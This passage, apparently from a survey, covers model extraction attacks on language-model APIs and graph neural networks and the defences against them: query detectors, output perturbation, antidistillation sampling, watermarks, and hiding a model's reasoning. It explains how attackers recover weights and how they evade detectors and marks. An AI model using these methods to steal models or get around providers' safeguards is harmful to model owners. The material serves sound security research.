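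$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

with hidden states (1, 2), (3, 1) and (0, 1). The matrix with rows (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1) fits equally well, with hidden states (−1, 2), (2, 1) and (−1, 1). In general, for any invertible square matrix $G$ whose size matches the hidden state,

$$W\,g(p)=(WG)\,\big(G^{-1}g(p)\big),$$

so the logits reveal $W$ only up to multiplication by $G$. This leaves more undetermined than the reordering and rescaling of units in a ReLU network. With a hidden size of 4,096, $G$ has almost 17 million entries. Carlini and colleagues show that the design of transformers could narrow the choice of $G$ to rotations and reflections, but they have no efficient method for doing so.

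Because of rounding, real logit vectors are never exact combinations of one another. The attack therefore computes their singular values, which measure how strongly the vectors vary in each independent direction, and looks for a sharp drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the number of large singular values stopped growing at 2,048. For five of six open models, the estimated size was within one of the true size. For GPT-2 Small, the attack found 757 instead of 768, which Carlini and colleagues traced to the model effectively using only 757 dimensions.

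Production services did not return all the logits, but some returned the probabilities of a few likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues combined these two features over many queries to reconstruct complete logit vectors. For less than 20 dollars, they recovered the whole final matrix, up to $G$, of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and confirmed hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048. They also determined the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo for under 200 dollars, and estimated that recovering its whole matrix would cost less than 2,000 dollars. OpenAI had approved the extraction beforehand and helped check the results, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

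The final matrix is a small part of a language model. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, it has 131 million entries, about 2% of the total. An attacker who has it still lacks the layers that compute the hidden state, so they can't generate text with it alone. The hidden size is useful mainly as a clue to the model's total size.

Matthew Finlayson, Xiang Ren and Swabha Swayamdipta used the same property in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden size at about 4,096, using queries that cost less than $1,000. They also noted that once an attacker knows the pattern among a model's logits, a limited number of logits determines the rest. In the example above, the first two are enough. The limits that Nie and colleagues calculated for lists of likely tokens still hold, because 20 logits are far too few for their victim model's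 hidden size of 1,024.

In 2025, Noah Golowich, Allen Liu and Abhishek Shetty built larger matrices in which each row represents a prompt and the columns hold the logits that follow different continuations, which can be several tokens long. These matrices were also close to low rank in the language models they tested, although the last layer limits the rank only for a single next token. They could also generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs for unrelated prompts.

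In a second paper, they proved that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any model with this property. Nie and colleagues stress that the proof assumes access to full probability vectors. The algorithm learns to predict text like the victim but does not recover its weights. Polynomial time only limits how fast the work grows with the problem's size, so a large model could still require an impractical number of queries. Even so, the result suggests that the simple structure Carlini and colleagues exploited extends beyond the last layer.

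### What exact recovery would take on a graph

Liu, Ma and colleagues trace the history of exact recovery from fully connected to convolutional networks. Their account doesn't establish whether anyone has recovered a GNN's weights exactly, but the formulas for GNNs show where the existing attack should work and where it would face problems.

The two-layer graph convolutional network that Wu and colleagues attacked has a single layer of ReLUs. Suppose an inductive version accepts a graph with only one node. The matrix $\hat A$ then has one entry, which is 1, and the network for a node with features $x$ reduces to

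$$f(x)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(xW^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\big).$$

This is an ordinary network with one hidden layer. With Cora's 1,433 features, seven classes and 16 hidden units, it would have about 23,000 weights, fewer than the smaller digit network that the 2020 attack recovered. Softmax is not a major obstacle, because differences between the log-probabilities equal differences between the logits, which are piecewise linear. An attacker who recovered both weight matrices from isolated nodes could run the copy on any graph, so message passing would not protect the model.

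The argument assumes that the service accepts isolated nodes with arbitrary numerical features and returns precise probabilities. Citation networks often describe a paper by which words it contains, so every feature is 0 or 1 and can't change in small steps. If the service returns only classes, the attacker would have to follow class boundaries, which took Ito and colleagues an enormous number of queries.

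A transductive model creates a further problem, because its nodes have neighbours that the attacker may not see. Suppose a hidden unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(m-0.5)$, where $m$ is the average feature of a node and its neighbours. For an isolated node, the bend occurs at a feature value of 0.5. If the node has two hidden neighbours with features 0.9 and 0.8, the average reaches 0.5 only when the node's own feature is −0.2. If the service accepts only values between 0 and 1, the attacker can't reach the bend. Even when they can reach it, they can't separate the unit's bias from the neighbours' contribution without knowing the neighbours' features.

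Each unit also applies the same weights at every node. When the attacker changes one node's features, the unit can switch at that node and at each of its neighbours, so the same weights can produce several bends. Convolutional networks also reuse weights in this way, and the attacks on them exploit it. On a graph, however, the number and position of the bends depend on edges and features that the attacker may not know.

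Graph attention networks would need a different approach. They use a softmax to calculate how much attention each neighbour gets, so the output is not piecewise linear in the features. Querying an isolated node avoids this problem because all the attention goes to the node itself, but the answers contain no information about the weights that govern attention. To recover those, the attacker would have to query nodes with neighbours and solve for a smooth function, which the methods for ReLU networks can't do.

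## Defences designed for images, applied to graphs and text

Recovering a model's exact weights requires access that few services give, so most defences target attackers who train a surrogate. The model's owner can check queries for signs of extraction, alter the answers to make them less useful for training, or plant a mark that later identifies a copy. Researchers developed many of these defences on image classifiers, and the defences often depend on properties that graphs and text lack.

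### Detecting extraction from the queries

PRADA, which Mika Juuti, Sebastian Szyller and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures distances between a customer's queries. For each new image, it finds the closest earlier image that the victim put in the same class and records the distance. These distances tend to follow a bell curve for ordinary customers, but synthetic queries disturb the pattern. In Jacobian-based augmentation, for example, every pixel changes by the same amount $\lambda$, so an altered image with $d$ pixel values lies $\lambda\sqrt d$ from the image it came from. With $\lambda=0.1$ and 784 pixels, that distance is 2.8, and many recorded distances are close to that value.

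PRADA checks the fit to a bell curve with the Shapiro–Wilk statistic. For $n$ distances in ascending order, $d_{(1)},\dots,d_{(n)}$, with mean $\bar d$,

$$W=\frac{\big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,d_{(i)}\big)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_{(i)}-\bar d)^2},$$

where the constants $a_i$ reflect how a sample from a bell curve would spread out. A perfect fit gives $W=1$. For three distances the constants are −0.707, 0 and 0.707, so the distances 2, 3 and 4 give 1, while 2.8, 2.8 and 5 give 0.75, the lowest value that three numbers can produce. PRADA raises an alarm when $W$ falls below a threshold. Juuti and colleagues report that it detected every extraction attack known at the time without false alarms. Those attacks relied heavily on synthetic queries, though, and an attacker who sends real photographs gives the test much less to detect.

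On graphs, PRADA often made the victim model less accurate for honest users. In GraphIP-Bench, Zhao and colleagues found that a victim protected by PRADA was 40.2% accurate on Cora, compared with 79.6% for a victim that only withheld its probabilities. On RomanEmpire, the figures were 19.7% and 42.7%. PRADA did not reduce accuracy on CiteSeer or PubMed. Cora is the smallest of the ten graphs, so its result conflicts with the paper's statement that PRADA preserves accuracy on the smaller graphs. These figures do not measure how many attacks PRADA catches.

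The test has little useful signal on a graph. The distance between two nodes' features ignores the edges, which also determine the victim model's output. If the victim model is transductive, customers and attackers choose from the same nodes, so an attacker's queries needn't look artificial.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tried PRADA's original test on text by measuring distances between sentence embeddings. It flagged 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of attackers. An adapted version, calibrated on ordinary text queries, caught 77.8% of pure attack traffic with 7.3% false alarms. This version also had to flag unusually high scores as well as low ones, because extraction traffic in text can be either more or less regular than ordinary traffic.

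Their own detector, from June 2026, compares a whole batch of incoming queries with batches from the service's past traffic. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For query embeddings $x_1,\dots,x_m$ from the new batch and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ from an old one,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j),$$

where $k$ is a similarity between 0 and 1 that falls as two embeddings move apart. Suppose film reviews have an average similarity of 0.7 to one another, Wikipedia sentences 0.6, and a review and a Wikipedia sentence 0.4. The score for a batch of each is $0.7+0.6-0.8=0.5$. For two batches of reviews it is $0.7+0.7-1.4=0$. The owner computes many scores between pairs of old batches and sets the alarm at the level that 95% of them stay below. This calibration needs no examples of attacks.

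Liu, Guo and Dong tested the detector on 14 combinations of ordinary and attack queries, in batches of 1,500. The table shows each detector's alarm rate, in per cent, by the attacker's share of the batch. SEAT, another detector from image research, looks for pairs of very similar queries. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far each query lies from the centre of ordinary traffic, allowing for the traffic's spread.

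| Detector | False alarms | 5% attack queries | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 100 |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 100 |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 77.8 |

These tests favoured the detector because the attack queries often came from a different kind of text than the ordinary traffic. For example, ordinary traffic for a film-review classifier consisted of film reviews, while several attacks used Wikipedia text. Ordinary traffic for a general chat service covers a much wider range of subjects.

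In a harder case from the October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, the queries for plain imitation (SeqKD) came from a fixed pool, 80% of which were prompts that real people had sent to chatbots. MMD flagged none of the 20 batches, and SEAT and PRADA flagged one each. MMD and SEAT caught all 20 batches from QEDKS, the attack that builds questions from templates and earlier answers, while PRADA caught none. The small batch size of 50 queries doesn't explain the failure on plain imitation, since the QEDKS batches were the same size. The benchmark's false alarm rates are very uncertain because they rest on four batches of ordinary queries, so PRADA's rate of 25% represents one flagged batch.

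An attacker can also try to avoid detection by choosing queries closer to normal traffic. When Liu, Guo and Dong changed one attack in this way, detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to between 70% and 78%, but the copy's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to about 67%. The detector also needs clean records of past traffic. When 5% of that traffic came from an attacker, false alarms rose from 1.1% to 62.7%.

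Detecting unusual queries works on both images and text, but it fails when the attacker has suitable real data, as Atli and colleagues had already warned for images.

### Noise, rounding and misdirection

An owner who can't identify attackers can make every answer less informative. Output perturbation does this by adding random noise to the logits. If two classes have logits of 2.0 and 1.7, and noise changes them to 1.8 and 1.9, an honest customer gets the wrong class. Less noise causes fewer such errors but hides less from an attacker.

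Rounding maps probabilities to a coarse scale. Two bits per probability allow four levels, such as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 then all round to 1/3, and the customer can no longer see which class had the highest probability. Returning only the top class avoids this problem, but customers lose the confidence scores.

Gradient redirection, which Mantas Mazeika, Bo Li and David Forsyth proposed in 2022, changes probabilities in a more calculated way. The owner trains a stand-in for the attacker's surrogate and picks a direction $z$ in which to push its weights, such as one that makes it less accurate. For class $k$, let $c_k$ be how far a training step towards that class would move the stand-in in the direction $z$. The owner replaces the true probabilities $r$ with the probabilities $q$ that solve

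$$\max_q\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_k\,c_k\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_{k=1}^{K}|q_k-r_k|\le\varepsilon .$$

If the answer is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and $c=(-1,\,0.5,\,2)$, the sum is −0.4, so training on the unaltered answer would move the surrogate away from the owner's chosen direction. With $\varepsilon=0.4$, the owner can shift 0.2 from the first class to the third, which changes the answer to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 and raises the sum to 0.2. The first class still has the highest probability, so a customer who needs only the class sees no difference.

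Adaptive misinformation, which Sanjay Kariyappa and Moinuddin Qureshi introduced in 2020, gives misleading answers only to queries that look unlike the victim's training data. They report that on image classifiers it lowered surrogates' accuracy by up to 40% and the victim's accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%.

Zhao and colleagues tested all four methods on graphs. The table gives the accuracy of the protected victim models in per cent. The first column is again the reference for undefended accuracy.

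| Graph | Top class only | Small noise | Large noise | Two-bit rounding | Gradient redirection | Adaptive misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.6 | 79.4 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 79.8 | 41.0 |
| CiteSeer | 68.8 | 67.6 | 66.3 | 53.9 | 68.4 | 39.8 |
| PubMed | 78.2 | 77.9 | 75.9 | 77.6 | 78.3 | 44.1 |
| Photo | 95.5 | 89.1 | 90.7 | 90.4 | 66.6 | 46.3 |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 39.5 | 37.7 | 37.8 | 30.2 | 38.2 | 19.9 |
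| RomanEmpire | 42.7 | 42.7 | 40.6 | 35.2 | 42.5 | 22.5 |

Adaptive misinformation transferred worst from images to graphs. It barely reduced the victim's accuracy in Kariyappa and Qureshi's image experiments but roughly halved it on most of these graphs. The defence uses a filter to separate ordinary queries from suspicious ones, and here the filter evidently treated ordinary test nodes as suspicious too. Small differences in the table mean little. On Photo, the victim was less accurate with small noise than with large noise, which suggests that the results vary by a few points for reasons other than the noise level.

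Gradient redirection had little overhead on every graph shown except Photo. But changes that preserve the top class can't mislead an attacker who ignores the probabilities. How much the attacker loses by ignoring them depends on the data. The copy of the 200-class bird classifier was much worse when trained on hard labels alone, but most graph tasks have few classes, and Wu and colleagues' attacks worked well with only hard labels. Hiding or distorting probabilities therefore protects a typical node classifier less than a bird classifier. Zhao and colleagues conclude from their benchmark that most defences leave GNNs easy to steal at medium query budgets.

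*Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming*, from August 2026, takes a different approach. Reprogramming usually means keeping a trained model's weights fixed and learning a transformation of its inputs or outputs. This could spare an owner from retraining the model, but the method is not among the twelve defences in GraphIP-Bench, so its results can't be compared directly with theirs.

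### Writing answers that teach less

A language model's owner can alter its answers in more ways than a classifier's owner can. A classifier's answer has one correct class, so the owner can change only the confidence scores without making the answer wrong. Text can express the same solution in many ways, so the owner of a language model can look for wording that still helps the customer but produces a poor copy when an attacker trains on it.

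Antidistillation sampling, by Yash Savani, Asher Trockman and colleagues (2025), does this token by token. As in gradient redirection, the owner keeps a stand-in for the surrogate, with weights $\theta$. Let $g$ be the direction in which changing those weights most increases the stand-in's errors on some set of tasks. For each possible next token $y$, the method computes

$$\Delta(y)=\frac{\log p(y;\theta+\varepsilon g)-\log p(y;\theta)}{\varepsilon},$$

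which is positive if a slightly worse stand-in would be more likely to write that token. Training on such a token pushes a surrogate towards the worse version. The victim then draws its next token with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\log q(y)}{\tau}+\lambda\,\Delta(y)\right),$$

where $q$ is its normal probability and $\tau$ the sampling temperature. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, with $\Delta$ values of −2 and 3. With $\tau=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the probabilities become 0.48 and 0.52. A larger $\lambda$ gives more protection, but it also makes the victim choose words that it considers less suitable.

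DOGe, also from 2025, retrains the victim's last layer to make its ordinary output harder to learn from. Trace rewriting, by Xinhang Ma and colleagues (2026), leaves the victim unchanged and uses a language model to rewrite each finished answer before the customer sees it.

Liu and colleagues tested these defences against three attacks, each using 1,000 queries. The victim was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the surrogates started from Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The table shows the surrogates' average accuracy in per cent.

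| Attack | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 57.3 |
| QEDKS | 63.3 | 59.8 | 63.8 | 62.6 |
| SODA | 57.7 | 58.3 | 57.5 | 57.1 |

Antidistillation sampling was the only defence with an effect of more than about one point, and only against QEDKS. It lowered that attack's accuracy by 3.5 points and its similarity to the victim from 0.142 to −0.074, roughly the level of unrelated texts.

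Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how each attack uses the answers. A simpler explanation is that SeqKD had learned very little. Even without a defence, its surrogate's similarity to the victim was −0.019. SeqKD's training was much lighter than QEDKS's, as in the benchmark's attack comparison. A defence can't remove abilities the surrogate never acquired, so these results are a weak test of the defence against successful imitation. Most of the queries were also general chat prompts, whereas Savani and colleagues designed antidistillation sampling for written reasoning.

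The benchmark measures the copies but not the altered answers, so it doesn't show what honest customers lose. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tests defences that act on a model's output, also with a fixed victim and surrogate. According to Liu and colleagues, it doesn't compare extraction attacks. Their results suggest that such a comparison matters, since the one sizeable effect appeared with only one attack.

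### Watermarks on graph models

An owner who fails to prevent extraction may still want to prove it. A common watermark is a set of secret inputs, called triggers, that the owner trains the model to answer in an unusual way. For example, the owner might train an image classifier to label any picture with a small yellow square in one corner as "ship". If a suspected copy also labels a picture of a cat with that square as "ship", the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The verification rate is the share of triggers that produce the secret answer.

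Copying the weights file copies this behaviour too, but a surrogate learns only from the attacker's queries. If none of them contained a yellow square, the surrogate's training data contains no direct evidence of the rule. Researchers already knew of this weakness in image models. Hengrui Jia and colleagues designed *Entangled Watermarks* (2021) to make the victim use the same internal features for triggers and ordinary inputs, so that a copy would be more likely to learn both. They could claim ownership of extracted copies with 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries.

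GraphIP-Bench measures watermark survival, which is the verification rate on the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues ran all twelve attacks on each protected victim for Computers, the Amazon product network, with a budget of a quarter of the test set's size. The table gives percentages, and fidelity is the median over the attacks.

| Method | Fidelity of surrogates | Verification on victim | Verification on surrogates |
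|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorWM | 71.1 | 100 | 59.2 |
| Integrity | 49.1 | 100 | 48.0 |
| RandomWM | 85.3 | 100 | 14.7 |
| SurviveWM | 74.6 | 100 | 10.0 |
| ImperceptibleWM | 84.3 | 100 | 0.0 |

Integrity is a fingerprint, not a watermark, because it plants nothing in the model. It records the victim's answers to chosen queries and compares a suspect's answers with them. The victim necessarily scores 100%, since its answers are compared with themselves. Surrogates matched 48.0% of the recorded answers, close to their general fidelity of 49.1%. On Photo, they matched 51.0%, although their fidelity was 75.7%. To serve as proof, these rates would have to be clearly higher than those of independently trained models.

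BackdoorWM, which works much like the yellow square, retained the most evidence of the four real watermarks on the Computers dataset. But on RomanEmpire, its verification rate on surrogates stayed between 0 and 5.9% across nine combinations of budget and answer type, so neither more queries nor fuller answers reliably transferred the watermark. SurviveWM did badly even though its developers built it to survive extraction. Zhao and colleagues repeated the tests of SurviveWM and BackdoorWM in each watermark's original set-up, and both again lost evidence.

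The perfect scores on the victim are less reliable than they appear in the table. In a separate test on seven homophilic graphs, the median verification rate on the protected victim was only 21.8% for SurviveWM and 72.0% for RandomWM, though it was 100% for BackdoorWM and ImperceptibleWM. The watermarks reduced the victims' accuracy by a median of between 0.1 and 3.9 points. ImperceptibleWM took about 11 minutes to train, compared with two seconds for BackdoorWM.

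### Marks in generated text

Owners of language models can in principle solve the problem with secret triggers by putting the mark into ordinary answers, so that anyone who trains on them also trains on the mark. Lexical watermarks, which Xuanli He, Qiongkai Xu and colleagues applied to text services in 2022, replace certain words with chosen synonyms. For example, a service might always write "film" instead of "movie". If ordinary writers use each half the time, a suspect model that writes "film" in 65 of 100 cases is three standard deviations above the expected 50. The test requires only the suspect's text. But an attacker can also count words and may notice a few strong preferences.

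Statistical provenance signals spread the mark over many tokens. In one common scheme, a secret key and the preceding words select a quarter of the vocabulary as "green" at each position, and the victim slightly favours green tokens. For a text of $T$ tokens with $G$ green ones and a green share of $\gamma$, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}} .$$

With 200 tokens and $\gamma=0.25$, ordinary text has about 50 green tokens. If the suspect's text has 70, $z$ is about 3.3, and the probability of a result at least this high by chance (the p-value) is about 0.0005. The green tokens change with the context, so counting individual tokens doesn't reveal them.

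Tom Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model trained on such text can inherit the preference, an effect they call radioactivity. They detected it with p-values below 0.00001 even when only 5% of the training text carried the mark. Liu and colleagues tested this method along with GINSEW and antidistillation fingerprinting (ADFP). GINSEW makes the victim's token probabilities rise and fall in a secret wave pattern, which the owner then looks for in the suspect model. ADFP favours tokens that should leave a strong trace in a copy.

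The table gives p-values for surrogates trained on unmarked and marked answers. If a method works, the p-value should be high for unmarked answers and very low for marked ones.

| Attack | Radioactivity, unmarked | Radioactivity, marked | ADFP, unmarked | ADFP, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 | 1 | 1 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| SODA | 0.028 | 0.177 | 1 | 1 |

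Neither method gave usable evidence. The radioactivity test would have flagged the QEDKS surrogate with high confidence even when its training data carried no mark. One possible reason is that the test treats tokens as independent, while answers to templated questions repeat many phrases. For SODA, the evidence against the unmarked copy was stronger than the evidence against the marked one.

Liu and colleagues say that GINSEW separated marked from unmarked copies most clearly under QEDKS. The signal was 24 times stronger in the marked copy, but both signal-to-noise ratios were below $10^{-19}$, so neither copy contained a measurable wave. These failures don't refute Sander and colleagues, because a thousand answers and a short training run may have been too little to pass on a mark.

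DuFFin, a fingerprint for language models, did no better. It compares a suspect model's answers to multiple-choice questions with the victim's. On 508 questions, the three extracted surrogates agreed with the victim 25%, 25% and 47% of the time, while four models that served as unrelated controls agreed 28% to 71% of the time. The surrogate scored higher in only 2 of the 12 surrogate-control pairs. The highest-scoring control, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is from the same family as the victim, so it may not be unrelated. The test may also measure competence more than ancestry, because two models that answer correctly will agree.

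### What rewriting does to the mark and the copy

An attacker could rewrite the answers automatically before training on them. Liu and colleagues tested two ways of doing this, using a Llama victim and plain imitation. The table gives each surrogate's accuracy in per cent and its similarity to the victim. Without any mark or rewriting, accuracy was 58.3 per cent and similarity was 0.374.

| Mark in the answers | No rewriting | First rewriting method | Second rewriting method |
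|---|---|---|---|
| ADFP | 60.3 / 0.325 | 56.7 / 0.140 | 48.9 / 0.035 |
| GINSEW | 56.3 / 0.376 | 56.2 / 0.167 | 51.1 / 0.047 |
| Radioactivity | 58.1 / 0.377 | 56.1 / 0.173 | 48.6 / 0.088 |

Both rewriting methods reduced the surrogate's similarity to the victim by more than half, and the second also lowered its accuracy by 5 to 11 points. The radioactivity detector found no evidence of copying even before rewriting, when its p-value was 0.31. The p-value rose to 0.53 with the first method and 0.80 with the second. ADFP found no signal before or after rewriting, and GINSEW's values were again close to zero. The experiment shows that rewriting can damage a copy, but not whether a strong mark would survive, because none of the marks reached the surrogate.

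In 2019, Krishna and colleagues tested a watermark and a detector of nonsense queries on BERT classifiers and found that more careful attackers could get around both.

### Withholding the reasoning

Commercial developers of language models have recently concentrated on hiding the model's written-out reasoning, or showing only a summary, because the reasoning is so useful for training a copy. Image and graph classifiers hardly need this defence. Their closest equivalent is to return the class and hide the probabilities.

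Anthropic says in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, that early evidence points to a drop of about 90 to 99% in the data that distillers harvest from Claude. The drop is measured in reasoning tokens extracted, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three kinds of measures. Anthropic controls how reasoning data moves between accounts, runs a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and bans or limits persistent offenders, who also have to pay for blocked queries. The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts and says it turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. It puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%.

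All these figures come from Anthropic, which also decides which accounts count as distillers, so the total omits any extraction it doesn't recognise. The measure also excludes final answers, which remain visible and from which a model can learn a great deal, as Nie and colleagues found with written solutions. A fall in harvested reasoning tokens therefore doesn't imply an equal fall in the quality of the copies.

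In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported a test in which automated attackers tried to recover hidden reasoning from an earlier prompt. They succeeded in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. The test doesn't depend on spotting real distillers among customers, but it is also internal, and both the model and the safeguards changed between the two results.

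OpenAI also tested whether hidden reasoning is worth protecting. It trained copies of the same starting model either on the exact reasoning or on what customers normally see, including summaries of the reasoning. The copies trained on exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests, and when more computing power was used, they kept some of that advantage after further reinforcement learning. Withholding the reasoning therefore makes a copy weaker, but the other copies were still learning from material that every paying customer receives.
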